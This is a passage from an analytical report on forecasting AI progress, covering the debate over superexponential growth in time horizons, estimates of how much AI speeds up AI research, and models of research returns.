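| Shortening per doubling | Months to a 1.5-month horizon | Months to a ten-year horizon | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 73 | never |
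| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

For Lifland's threshold, increasing the shortening from zero to 10% makes the date three years earlier, moving it from spring 2031 to April 2028. At 15%, the date is July 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for uncertainty in the first doubling time, but in the original model they fixed the shortening at 10%.

Acceleration also makes the choice of threshold less important. The time between reaching the two forecasters' thresholds is 28 months if the doubling time is constant, eight months if it shortens by 10%, and four months if it shortens by 15%. A forecaster who expects a constant doubling time therefore has to define what an AI must be able to do more precisely than one who is confident of strong acceleration.

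The full model also speeds up progress as AI takes over research, so even the runs labelled exponential are superexponential in calendar time, as titotal points out. The label describes growth before any automation of research, and Lifland and Jurkovic later edited their text to make this explicit. The speedup narrows the gap between the results of the two growth shapes. With every parameter at Lifland's median, the model predicts a superhuman coder in January 2027 with superexponential growth and in September 2028 with exponential growth.

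### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

The starting horizon H₀ does not appear in T₀/α, so a curve with the same first doubling time would reach infinity after 45 months from any starting horizon. titotal credits a Reddit user with an extreme test of this, which ran the full simulation from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

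In such a run, getting from 15 nanoseconds to ten working years takes 52 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, they would take almost 20 years. If each is 10% shorter than the one before, the formula gives 44.8 months, and the curve reaches infinity at 45 months. The curve takes 44 of those months to reach 15 minutes, then less than four weeks to reach ten working years.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, from late 2025, answers that the test changes one parameter when it should change two. The project thinks the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI systems already are. Someone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling, so that the doubling time is still 4.5 months when the horizon reaches 15 minutes. This shifts the whole curve to the right. If the horizon started at 15 nanoseconds,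 the first doubling would have to take about 16 years, and the horizon would become infinite after about 160 years.

That answers the objection that the forecast is absurd, but the forecast still depends heavily on the measured doubling time. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the present doubling time. METR's estimates of the doubling time range from 89 to 196 days, depending on the window of data, so the horizon would become infinite in 2.4 to 5.4 years. The calculation should use the growth rate at the present horizon, which a long window understates if growth is accelerating. A short window may catch a temporary burst. titotal objects to the whole procedure for this reason, drawing a comparison with Moore's law, the long-run trend in the number of transistors on a chip, which has had many temporary fast and slow stretches.

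### Do longer tasks need fewer new skills?

Lifland and Jurkovic suggested that for people, the step from one-month tasks to two-month tasks is smaller than the step from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. A working month of 160 hours is 4.3 doublings longer than an eight-hour day, so if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the later step takes 63% as long as the earlier one. They were not sure that the later step is also smaller for AI, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

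titotal doubts the claim even for people. An amateur can do a week's programming job by following tutorials and copying code, but a year's job requires someone with years of experience. The objection is stronger for language models, which learn from huge numbers of examples, since far more examples and tutorials exist for short tasks than for long ones. A supporter of the curve would need some measure of difficulty that actually falls by 10% with each doubling, and titotal finds none in the forecast.

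Lifland's reply divides skills into specialised knowledge and what he calls long-horizon agency, which includes planning, splitting a task into parts, and noticing and correcting mistakes. Getting from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more knowledge, while getting from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes better agency, which a worker applies repeatedly at every level of a large project. Long tasks therefore require more similar skills than short tasks do, and an AI that improves at one long task should improve at many others too. He offers this as an aid to intuition and acknowledges that it is less precise than the argument from infinite horizons.

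He also tested the 10% against his own judgement. He estimated the relative difficulty of different steps without looking at what his answers would imply for the formula. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks implied that each doubling takes 7% less progress than the one before. Comparing one to four weeks with one to four years implied 30% less. His estimates therefore imply that a formula with one constant shortening accelerates too much at short horizons relative to long ones. He expects substantial acceleration to begin at horizons between weeks and months.

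With a factor of 0.7, each doubling takes 30% less time than the one before. That factor would have produced an infinite horizon in June 2026, 15 months after the start of the AI 2027 curve. Lifland rejected 0.7 as a general value because it fits past data badly and seems too aggressive compared with other trends. He tried other functions but found none that was about as simple and matched his intuitions better, so he kept the formula. He describes his experiment as weak evidence, and it measures only one person's sense of the difficulty of projects that no AI has yet attempted.

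### Will horizons ever be infinite?

Another argument for acceleration is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. Doubling at a constant rate never produces an infinite number, so if such an AI ever exists, the horizon must at some stage have grown faster than exponentially. The AI Futures Project quotes this argument from the paper in which METR introduced the measure.

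In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic mentioned this argument only in a note and did not fully endorse it. METR scores an AI by its absolute success rate, whether or not people would do better. If success keeps falling as tasks get longer, it eventually drops below 80%, so the horizon is finite even for an AI that is far better than any person. METR's logistic curve always falls towards zero, so it always gives a finite horizon.

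titotal considers the idea of an infinite horizon unreasonable in itself. Taken literally, it would require an AI to do tasks that a person could complete only in infinite time. An AI that could reliably do the work of a thousand years would already be extremely powerful, and its horizon would still be finite.

The AI Futures Project thinks much of this disagreement comes from two meanings of task length. If length means intrinsic difficulty, some tasks will always be too hard for any AI. But METR defines length as the time a person needs, so an AI with an infinite horizon only has to succeed often enough at whatever people can do. The project distinguishes three possibilities for an AI with better long-horizon skills than people: its success rate might rise with task length, fall but level off above 80%, or drop below 80% only for extremely long tasks. It considers the last possibility,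 the only one with a finite horizon, substantially less likely than the other two.

Lifland supports this with a thought experiment about human programmers sped up a hundredfold. In the time allowed for a task, such a programmer could make 100 attempts. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, and the programmer can recognise a success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. This result depends heavily on the programmer being able to recognise success, and for a large research project it may take years to find out whether the work was any good.

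Even if all of this is right, it implies little about the next few years. The horizon could double at a constant rate until it reached a hundred working years and only then accelerate sharply, in which case the exponential would still give the right date for an AI that can replace programmers. The AI Futures Project considers such a late, abrupt change conceivable but expects the acceleration to become noticeable earlier. That expectation depends on the argument about skills.

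### The recent speed-up as evidence

Lifland and Jurkovic also pointed to the faster growth in METR's data since 2024, while warning that few data points supported it. Either a smoothly accelerating curve or a single switch from a slow exponential to a faster one could produce this pattern. titotal adds that METR's own report allowed for a one-time boost from training AI to act as an agent, after which growth would slow again. The AI Futures Project says it relies more on the conceptual arguments and agrees that the speed-up is not strong evidence.

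In the original forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic also argued that the trend would look more superexponential after accounting for the shrinking delay between training a system and releasing it. Reportedly, GPT-4 came out seven months after its main training run ended, and xAI's Grok 3 after only one. But METR plots systems by release date, so if the earlier systems existed months before their release and the later ones did not, the real interval between them was longer than the plot suggests, and real growth was slower. After titotal pointed this out, Lifland agreed to remove the argument, and the two have since withdrawn it.

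### How little the measurements distinguish

With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the AI 2027 curve would have reached an 80% horizon of 82 minutes by February 2026, 11 months after its start. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would have been 95 minutes, and with 15% less, 105 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had an 80% horizon of little more than an hour on METR's enlarged task set, somewhat below all three predictions. The predictions differ by less than 30%, which is too little for this measurement to distinguish between them, because METR's choice of curve for success rates can alone change the system's 80% horizon by a factor of two. The same three assumptions differ much more on when the horizon reaches ten years, which they put at 73, 37 and 28 months after the start, respectively.

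titotal demonstrates the problem with two curves fitted to the METR data available in mid-2025, each with three adjustable numbers. One is the AI 2027 formula, without any speed-up from automated research. The best fit starts at 9.5 minutes, with a first doubling of 4.6 months and a shortening of 8.4%. The other, which titotal calls "quadexp", also accelerates but never reaches infinity. The two fit the data almost equally well. By 2030 the horizon is infinite on the first curve and a few months on the second.

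To show how wide the choice is, titotal drew six curves that someone could defend with plausible arguments about which data to trust. He endorsed none of them. The dates below show when each curve reaches the AI 2027 forecasters' thresholds.

| Curve | 1.5-month horizon | Ten-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 formula, Jurkovic's values, with research speed-up | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
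| Exponential at the 2024–2025 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| "Quadexp" | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Exponential at the long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Levels off at ten hours | never | never |

Mid-2026 passed without a superhuman coder, as the success rates of OpenAI's agents on real research tasks show. This counts against the curves at the top of the table. But it tests the shape, starting rate and threshold together, so a defender of acceleration can keep the shape and choose a smaller shortening. The remaining curves still range from 2027 to never. The AI Futures Project did not dispute this part of the critique and wrote that it would have suited the project's own blog.

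How much data would settle the matter? Li and colleagues calculate this for an idealised case in which improvements arrive at random intervals. The observer knows the starting rate and has to decide only whether the rate is constant or rises by a known factor with every improvement. To keep the probability of either mistake at 5%, the observer needs roughly

n = 3.19 · ℓ^(−2/3)

improvements, where ℓ is the natural logarithm of that factor. The formula is exact only in the limit of very small ℓ.

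If each doubling of the horizon counts as one improvement and takes 10% less time on average, ℓ is 0.105 and n is about 14. Starting at 15 minutes, 14 doublings lead to a horizon of two working years, well past Jurkovic's threshold, so a forecaster who waited for statistical proof of acceleration could get it only after the milestone. Fewer doublings would be enough if those of a measured trend are more regular than the random intervals in the paper, as they may be. But no real observer knows the starting rate exactly, which raises the number of doublings needed.

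### The revision of June 2025

Lifland published a revised version of the timelines model in June 2025, in an appendix dated 7 May. The revision replaced the fixed 10% with a range of values, which moved the median date for a superhuman coder by only one month. The shortening strongly affects a single run, but the simulation draws many values, some above 10% and some below, and their effects on the median largely cancel out. The range affects the spread of the dates more than the median.

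If such a range extends down to zero, the average date stops being useful, because the time to infinity, T₀/α, grows without limit as α approaches zero. Li and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their own model. If the growth exponent could be arbitrarily close to the critical value, the expected waiting time is infinite, even counting only the cases in which capability is certain to reach infinity. The median remains finite, so forecasters have good reason to report it instead.

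The revision also changed when acceleration begins. The original model fixed at the start of each run whether growth would be superexponential. In the revised model, a quarter of the runs accelerate from the start and a tenth slow down. In the rest, the horizon grows exponentially until it reaches a randomly drawn length, then accelerates. By titotal's count, about 90% of runs now accelerate eventually, compared with 45% under Lifland's original probabilities. Many do so later, and on balance the change moved the median back by five months.

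titotal finds the delayed runs hard to justify. They treat present growth as exponential, so the recent speed-up in METR's data can't support them, and only the argument about skills remains. Lifland's reason for the delay is that he considers the case for acceleration stronger at longer horizons. The delay matches the intuition he later described, in which acceleration begins between weeks and months. It also makes acceleration harder to test now, because a delayed run predicts nothing unusual until horizons are much longer.

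Together, the changes moved the median of the time-horizon version from August 2027 to February 2029. Most of the shift came from treating diminishing returns to research differently, and relatively little came from the shape of the horizon curve.

### The question in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 kept the rule but applied it to effective compute. Each doubling of the time horizon requires d times as many orders of magnitude of effective compute as the one before. If d is 1, the horizon grows exponentially as long as effective compute does. Lifland's median for d is 0.92. With steady growth in effective compute, each doubling then takes 8% less time than the last, and the horizon becomes infinite after 12.5 times the present doubling time instead of ten.

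This change separates two possible causes of acceleration in the horizon. Longer tasks may require ever less additional effective compute, or AI may speed up research so that effective compute itself grows faster. The AI Futures Project expects the first effect for time horizons, which compare AI with people, but not for every measure. Its best guess is that the Epoch Capabilities Index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. By then the project had become more confident that time horizons grow superexponentially, and wrote that it should have given this a probability above 45%.

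The choice of shape has a large effect in this model too, but only if the fast recent growth does not last. With Kokotajlo's parameters in December 2025, the median date for an Automated Coder was 2029. When he switched to a purely exponential trend and changed nothing else, the median moved to 2034. When he also assumed a doubling time of about four months, in line with recent growth, it moved to 2030.

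Kokotajlo doubted that he should leave everything else unchanged. Someone who believes that horizons grow exponentially probably has a different idea of what a long horizon means, and might choose a different threshold for the Automated Coder. The five-year figure therefore measures how the model responds to one parameter, and someone who adjusted the other assumptions to fit exponential growth could arrive at a different date.

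Kokotajlo preferred a superexponential curve on theoretical grounds, but at the time he leaned towards a different explanation of the recent speed-up. He suspected that the expansion of reinforcement learning had given a temporary boost. Scores on other benchmarks had also begun to rise faster, although nobody had a theoretical reason to expect superexponential growth on those. If so, the boost would end once reinforcement learning took up most of the training budget, and growth would fall back towards its long-run average. He thought a slowdown within a year or two more likely than not, but still considered it possible that the data showed the beginning of a steep rise towards infinity.

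The systems released by April 2026 instead stayed on the faster trend. This counts against an early return to the old rate, but it fits both a lasting faster exponential and an accelerating curve. Since August 2026 the model has relied mainly on uplift, so the modeller doesn't have to guess the shape of the horizon curve but does have to know how large the uplift is today and how fast it is growing.

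## How much AI speeds up AI research

Uplift is hard to measure because a company that uses AI every day can't be compared with an identical company doing the same work without it. Estimates for 2026 range from 1.04 to 4, partly because researchers disagree and partly because they use the same term for several kinds of speed-up.

### Coding, research and capability growth

Coding uplift is how much AI speeds up writing software. Researcher uplift is how much it speeds up a researcher's whole job, which also includes choosing questions, designing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. Capability growth depends on research and on how many chips a company has for experiments and training. AI can therefore double the speed of coding without doubling the speed of research or capability growth.

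Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives a cautious estimate of how much of the gain survives the step from coding to research. If coding takes up a share s of the job and AI makes it g times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/g)

If coding is half of a researcher's job and AI doubles coding speed, the whole job goes 1.33 times as fast. Even infinitely fast coding would only double the researcher's speed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic describes its experience as a textbook example of Amdahl's law, because Claude generates so much code that human review has become the bottleneck.

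Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions. In practice they write more code when code becomes cheap, for instance to run extra checks. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, allows for this with a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

U = M^β

Here U is researcher uplift, M is the factor by which code output has grown, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median answer of the people he asked. With that value, doubling code output gives a researcher uplift of √2, or about 1.41.

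To allow for the chips that experiments need, Kwa uses Greenblatt's estimate that research progress speeds up by roughly

U^0.55 · C^0.45

where C is the factor by which computing power has grown. With computing power held constant, an uplift of 1.41 makes research progress 1.21 times as fast. Training runs meanwhile get larger whether or not AI helps with the research. If better algorithms supply half the growth in effective compute, making them arrive 21% faster raises total growth by about 10%. In this example a doubling of coding speed adds a tenth to capability growth, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

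Modellers also distinguish serial from parallel uplift. A serial uplift of 2 is equivalent to every researcher working twice as fast, while a parallel uplift of 2 is equivalent to having twice as many researchers. Extra people duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate, so the parallel figure is larger for the same gain. By default, the AI Futures Model converts parallel coding uplift to serial by taking roughly the square root. Its median parallel uplift for the start of 2026 was 1.8, or about 1.3 in serial terms.

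### Randomised trials

METR ran a trial of AI coding tools from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest because the tools were of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet generation. The gap of about 40 percentage points between the believed and measured effects is still a reason to be careful with surveys.

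METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 and reported the results the next February. It covered 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and new developers 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero effect. The central estimates correspond to speed-up factors of 1.22 and 1.04.

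METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI, so the trial lost many of the people who expected to benefit most. Of those who stayed, 30% to 50% said they did not submit some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would have taken 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

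An example shows how large this bias could be. Suppose a developer has 100 hours of work, measured by how long it would take without AI. AI triples the developer's speed on 30 of those hours and cuts the time for the rest by 4%. The whole job takes about 77 hours, a speed-up of 1.3. If the developer submits only the other 70 hours of tasks, the trial would measure a speed-up of 1.04. METR does not know how much work its developers withheld, but it thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on their speed-up.

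Some developers also abandoned tasks on which they could not use AI, and one finished none of these tasks. Others ran an agent (an AI system that works through a task by itself) on one task while doing another, and could not easily report how long either had taken. The trial's measurements were therefore least reliable for heavy users of agents, who are probably the developers most like the staff of an AI company.

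### What workers report

Surveys don't require people to give up AI, but respondents have to imagine how their work would have gone without it. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, from February to April 2026 and published the results in May. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. On three questions about the value of their work, the median reported gains were between 1.4-fold and twofold.

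Value and speed differ because AI changes which tasks people do. A researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in one hour instead of ten, a tenfold speed-up on that task. But the researcher would never have built the dashboard without AI, and it may add little to the project. METR thinks value is closer to what a takeoff model needs, though it is harder for respondents to estimate.

The value figures also have weaknesses. METR designed two of its questions to get roughly equivalent answers, but the answers differed noticeably. Only about 2% of the people it contacted by email responded. Its own employees reported the smallest gains, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

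The highest widely cited estimate is a fourfold speed-up, the geometric mean of responses to an Anthropic staff survey in April 2026. The figure appears to come from a Slack poll of 130 people. METR suspects that respondents count the time they would have needed for everything they now do with AI, including work they would otherwise have skipped. If their speed and value gains differ in the same proportion as those in METR's survey, a fourfold speed-up corresponds to an increase in value by a factor of roughly 1.9 to 2.7. This conversion is rough because the two groups do different work.

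Epoch AI looked for outside evidence in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Three AI models estimated how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, 41 core contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026. The share was 2% a year earlier (only about two days out of 101) and 1% in the last quarter of 2025, so most of the increase came in 2026. Epoch treats the estimates as an upper bound on time saved, for the same reason that speed exceeds value in METR's survey. The estimates also varied between models, and on a typical change the highest was 2.5 times the lowest.

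### From Anthropic's code output to its pace of research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's contributors each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, Kwa's formula converts this into a researcher uplift of √8, or about 2.8, even with no AI help on other tasks.

This result depends little on how easily extra code can replace other research work. Kwa tests this with a more general production function that includes an elasticity of substitution, which is higher when one kind of work can more easily replace another. At an elasticity of 0.5, researchers need more of the other work to make use of extra code. They would cut coding to 17% of their time, so eightfold output would require them to code 23 times as fast. At an elasticity of 3, they would spend 95% of their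 time coding and would need to code only 4.2 times as fast. The researcher uplift is 2.75 in the first case and 3.07 in the second, because faster coding matters less when people spend less time on it. The estimate is this stable partly by luck, since the effect of the elasticity almost cancels when output grows by a factor near 7.4, which is close to eight.

This assumes that a line of code today is as valuable as one from 2024. Kwa also models the more likely case, in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and gets an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early 2025 trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. A middle value of 1.83 would reduce the increase from eightfold to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2. Some of the new code may be barely useful, and some researchers may write it because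 they enjoy working with AI.

Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is 2.5. His METR colleague Nate Rush thinks the real increase in useful code may be closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold, which by the same formula would give an uplift of 1.6. By Greenblatt's formula with constant computing power, these uplifts would speed up research progress by factors of 1.7 and 1.3. The disagreement is about the quality of the code, so Anthropic could narrow it by checking a sample of its code.

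In April 2026, Anthropic assessed its overall pace in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document that reports on the model's abilities and risks. It judged the acceleration to be "well short of" a sustained doubling attributable to AI, with the gains mainly in carrying out engineering work and less in research judgement. Anthropic has not published its method, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. The conclusion is compatible with a researcher uplift well above 2, because by Greenblatt's formula the pace doubles only when uplift reaches about 3.5. Kwa thought in July that uplift could reach that level within roughly a year.

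The faster rise of Anthropic's internal capability index since October 2025 is also consistent with the system card, which was only about the part of the rise due to AI assistance. The index also rises when Anthropic buys more chips.

| Evidence | What it measures | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial with 16 developers, early 2025 | Time per task | 0.84 | Timed tasks |
| Follow-up trial, returning developers | Time per task | 1.22 | Timed tasks |
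| Follow-up trial, new developers | Time per task | 1.04 | Timed tasks |
| Survey of 349 technical workers, 2026 | Value of work | 1.4–2 | Self-reported |
| Same survey | Speed | 3 | Self-reported |
| Survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | Productivity | 4 | Self-reported |
| Calculation from Anthropic's code output | Researcher uplift | about 2.5 | Company's own code counts and a formula |
| Anthropic system card, April 2026 | Overall pace of progress | well below 2 | Company's own assessment |

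### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its research and development Claude performs. The index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* At level 0, AI plays no part. At level 3, it does large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. At level 5, it works without human involvement. Anthropic classified its work using internal records such as Slack messages.

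Claude led 26% of the work that Anthropic measured in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the measured work was at level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5. These are the company's own figures.

The index measures how much of the work involves AI, and a modeller cannot convert that into a speed-up without knowing how much time people save. The published percentages are compatible with quite different speed-ups. If the work that Claude leads took no human time and everything else went at its old speed, the overall speed-up would be 1/0.74, or 1.35. If people also did the level 3 work twice as fast, the speed-up would be 2.4. If supervision takes nearly as long as doing the task, the speed-up is close to 1.

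A similar calculation appears in Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, where human researchers concentrate on the tasks that AI cannot do. Even with unlimited AI labour, those tasks limit research output to

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what people would produce alone. Here α is the share of tasks that AI can perform and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If no task can replace another, σ is zero and the limit for α = 26% is again 1.35. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 it is 2.2. At α = 90% the limits are 10 and about 370, so a modeller's assumption about substitution matters much more once AI does most of the work.

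Tadepalli notes that AI companies publish different statistics on research acceleration, and it is unclear whether any of them are what forecasters most need. Anthropic's index can at least show how quickly AI is taking over tasks, if the company keeps classifying tasks the same way.

### The three-parameter uplift model

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published a simple way to get from uplift to a date for an Automated Coder. It extrapolates coding uplift minus one. Without AI help, uplift is 1, so subtracting one leaves the part that AI adds. If U₀ is today's uplift and T is the time in which the added part doubles, then after a time t

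U(t) = 1 + (U₀ − 1) · 2^(t/T)

and uplift reaches the milestone value U* after

t = T · log₂((U* − 1)/(U₀ − 1)).

Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. The quantity that doubles is the uplift minus 1, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the milestone in May 2028 if the starting point is August 2026. Uplift is 3 after five months, 5 after ten, 9 after 15 and 17 after 20.

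Subtracting one from uplift makes a large difference to the forecast date. When uplift is 2 and the added part doubles in five months, total uplift is growing at a rate that would double it in ten months. If a forecaster held that slower rate constant, uplift would take 3.3 doublings, or 33 months, to grow from 2 to 20.

To estimate today's uplift, Kokotajlo treats the follow-up trial's figure of 1.04 as a kind of lower bound. Kokotajlo also uses a private estimate by Greenblatt that AI multiplies research and development labour by 1.7. That estimate covers all research and development work, so Kokotajlo presumes the multiplier for coding alone would be higher.

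The milestone value of 20 is based on the full AI Futures Model, which puts uplift at 32 in the median case when an Automated Coder arrives. Kokotajlo lowered it because the full model doesn't account for the possibility that AI does coding tasks less efficiently than people. A commenter on the post questioned whether any speed-up could define this milestone, since a company whose programmers work 20 times as fast with AI still can't dismiss them if the AI can do nothing without them. The objection is valid for the simple model but less so for the full model, which defines the milestone as the point where AI alone can do the full range of coding tasks and then calculates the uplift at that point.

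### How Kokotajlo arrived at five months

The doubling time comes from two surveys of Anthropic employees. In September 2025, respondents put their uplift at 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Seven months later, respondents put it at 4 with Claude Mythos Preview. The uplift above 1 therefore grew from 0.25 to 3, a factor of 12. That is 3.6 doublings in seven months, or about one every two months.

Kokotajlo adjusted this figure before using it. Mythos Preview was well above the long-term trend of Anthropic's capability index, so part of the jump came from an unusually strong model. The AI Futures Project therefore replaced the model's actual release date with the date when the trend would have reached the same capability. This spread the 3.6 doublings over about a year and lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then raised it to five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt,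 who both felt that uplift was growing more slowly.

He acknowledges that the employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this affects the doubling time only if the bias has grown. That is true if they exaggerate the added part of the uplift (the amount above 1) by a constant factor, but not if they exaggerate the whole uplift by a constant factor. For example, dividing both answers by 1.2 gives 1.04 and 3.3, so the added part grows more than fiftyfold instead of twelvefold, and the doubling time is shorter.

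Because the starting value of 0.25 is so small, modest errors in it greatly change the estimated doubling time. In another Anthropic survey, engineers and researchers reported a productivity gain of 50%. If the multiplier therefore starts at 1.5 instead of 1.25, the added part starts at 0.5 and grows sixfold, which is 2.6 doublings. After the same correction for trend, the doubling time is 4.8 months, almost exactly Kokotajlo's final value.

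The two groups of respondents were also different. The figure of 1.25 is the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the figure of 4 is a geometric mean from the later staff survey. Part of the apparent growth may come from the change in respondents and in how Anthropic summarised their answers. However, heavy users would normally be expected to report more uplift, so the change in respondents could instead make growth look slower than it was.

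METR's survey provides a rough comparison, since the same people estimated the value gain from AI for different years. They put it at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, so the part above 1 doubled every seven months. They predicted 2.5 for March 2027, when Kokotajlo's curve passes 3.6. Respondents had to remember the 2025 figure, and value across many technical jobs may grow more slowly than coding speed at an AI company. Still, the comparison suggests that a five-month doubling time is not especially cautious.

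### Uplift between today and full automation

A modeller who has chosen today's uplift and the uplift at a milestone still needs the values in between, because they determine how soon the milestone arrives.

The AI 2027 timelines model filled the gap by interpolating the logarithm of uplift. If AI had covered half the distance to a superhuman coder, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, the logarithm of uplift was also halfway to its final value. For a fraction p of the distance,

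U = U₀^(1−p) · U*^p

The alternative in the table interpolates the logarithm of (uplift − 1), as the three-parameter model does. Both interpolations start from an illustrative uplift of 1.1 and end at 5, the multiplier for a superhuman coder in the AI 2027 takeoff model.

| Share of the distance covered | Interpolating log(uplift) | Interpolating log(uplift − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
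| 25% | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 75% | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 100% | 5 | 5 |

Halfway to the milestone, the AI 2027 rule adds 130% to the speed of research and the alternative adds about 60%. The modellers had no measurements of intermediate uplift when they chose their rule. A bug in the same step of their code raised the intermediate values further. The AI Futures Project's new model has much lower values, and the project later attributed about half the difference to the bug and half to the rule. With Lifland's median parameters, lower intermediate uplift and a correction for diminishing returns to research together delayed the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder by about two years.

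The AI Futures Model of December 2025 calculates coding uplift from the share of coding tasks that AI can automate, instead of interpolating. As effective compute grows, that share rises along a logistic curve, and AI becomes more efficient at the tasks it can already do. The model divides human programmers and the chips that run AI coders among tasks to maximize output. It then combines the output of all the tasks, assuming that one task can only slightly substitute for another, so the tasks that AI does badly limit the total. The coding uplift is this total compared with what the programmers would produce alone.

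A stripped-down version shows why uplift minus one grows roughly exponentially. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), AI that automates a share f of the work speeds up the labour by a factor of 1/(1 − f), because people can concentrate on what is left. The part that AI adds is therefore

U − 1 = f / (1 − f)

If f, the share of research work that AI does, follows a logistic curve that levels off at 100%, then f/(1 − f), which equals U − 1, is exactly e^(k(x − x₀)). Here U is the uplift, x is the logarithm of effective compute, k sets the steepness of the curve and x₀ is the value of x at which AI does half the work. Each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies U − 1 by the same amount, and if effective compute grows exponentially over time, so does U − 1. In this version, an uplift of 2 corresponds to 50% automation and an uplift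 of 20 to 95%.

The full model differs from this mainly near the Automated Coder milestone. Its logistic curve would level off slightly above 100%, because otherwise people would always remain better than AI at some important coding tasks. The share reaches 100% while the curve is still rising, so U − 1 doubles faster and faster as AI approaches the milestone.

Calibration becomes harder once today's uplift is well above 1, because recent progress already includes some help from AI. Earlier versions of the AI Futures Model ignored this. They calculated the current growth of effective compute as if people had worked without AI, and matched that growth to the observed rise in time horizons. The simulation then applied this relationship to a faster trajectory that included AI assistance. This in effect counted part of the speed-up twice, so the model predicted an Automated Coder too early. The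 AI Futures Project removed the approximation in August 2026. It has also lowered its estimate of how much AI was already speeding up software research when the AI 2027 scenario began.

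## Returns to research effort

The uplift measures how much extra research effort AI supplies. A simulation also needs an estimate of how much progress that effort brings, because research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. If it gets harder slowly enough that the return to research effort, r, is above 1, AI that does its own research improves faster and faster. If r is below 1, each improvement brings less than the one before, and the acceleration fades. Estimates of r for AI software efficiency run from just under 1 to about 1.9, but accounting for the chips that experiments need can push all of them below 1.

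### The research equation

Most takeoff models borrow an equation from the economics of growth. As Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains, it comes from a 1995 theory by the economist Charles Jones, in which diminishing returns make explosive growth hard to achieve. Leaving out a constant that only sets the units, it is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software. Modellers usually measure it as efficiency, so A doubles when the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability. E is research effort, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. The exponent λ is the return to effort at any one moment. Doubling effort doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by less if λ is lower, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is how fast ideas get harder to find.

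Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

g = E^λ / A^β

If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate from a given research effort. A research staff of constant size therefore improves software by a smaller percentage each year.

The supplement to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has central values of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so the ratio r = λ/β is 1.386.

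### Why a doubling of effort speeds up growth only for a time

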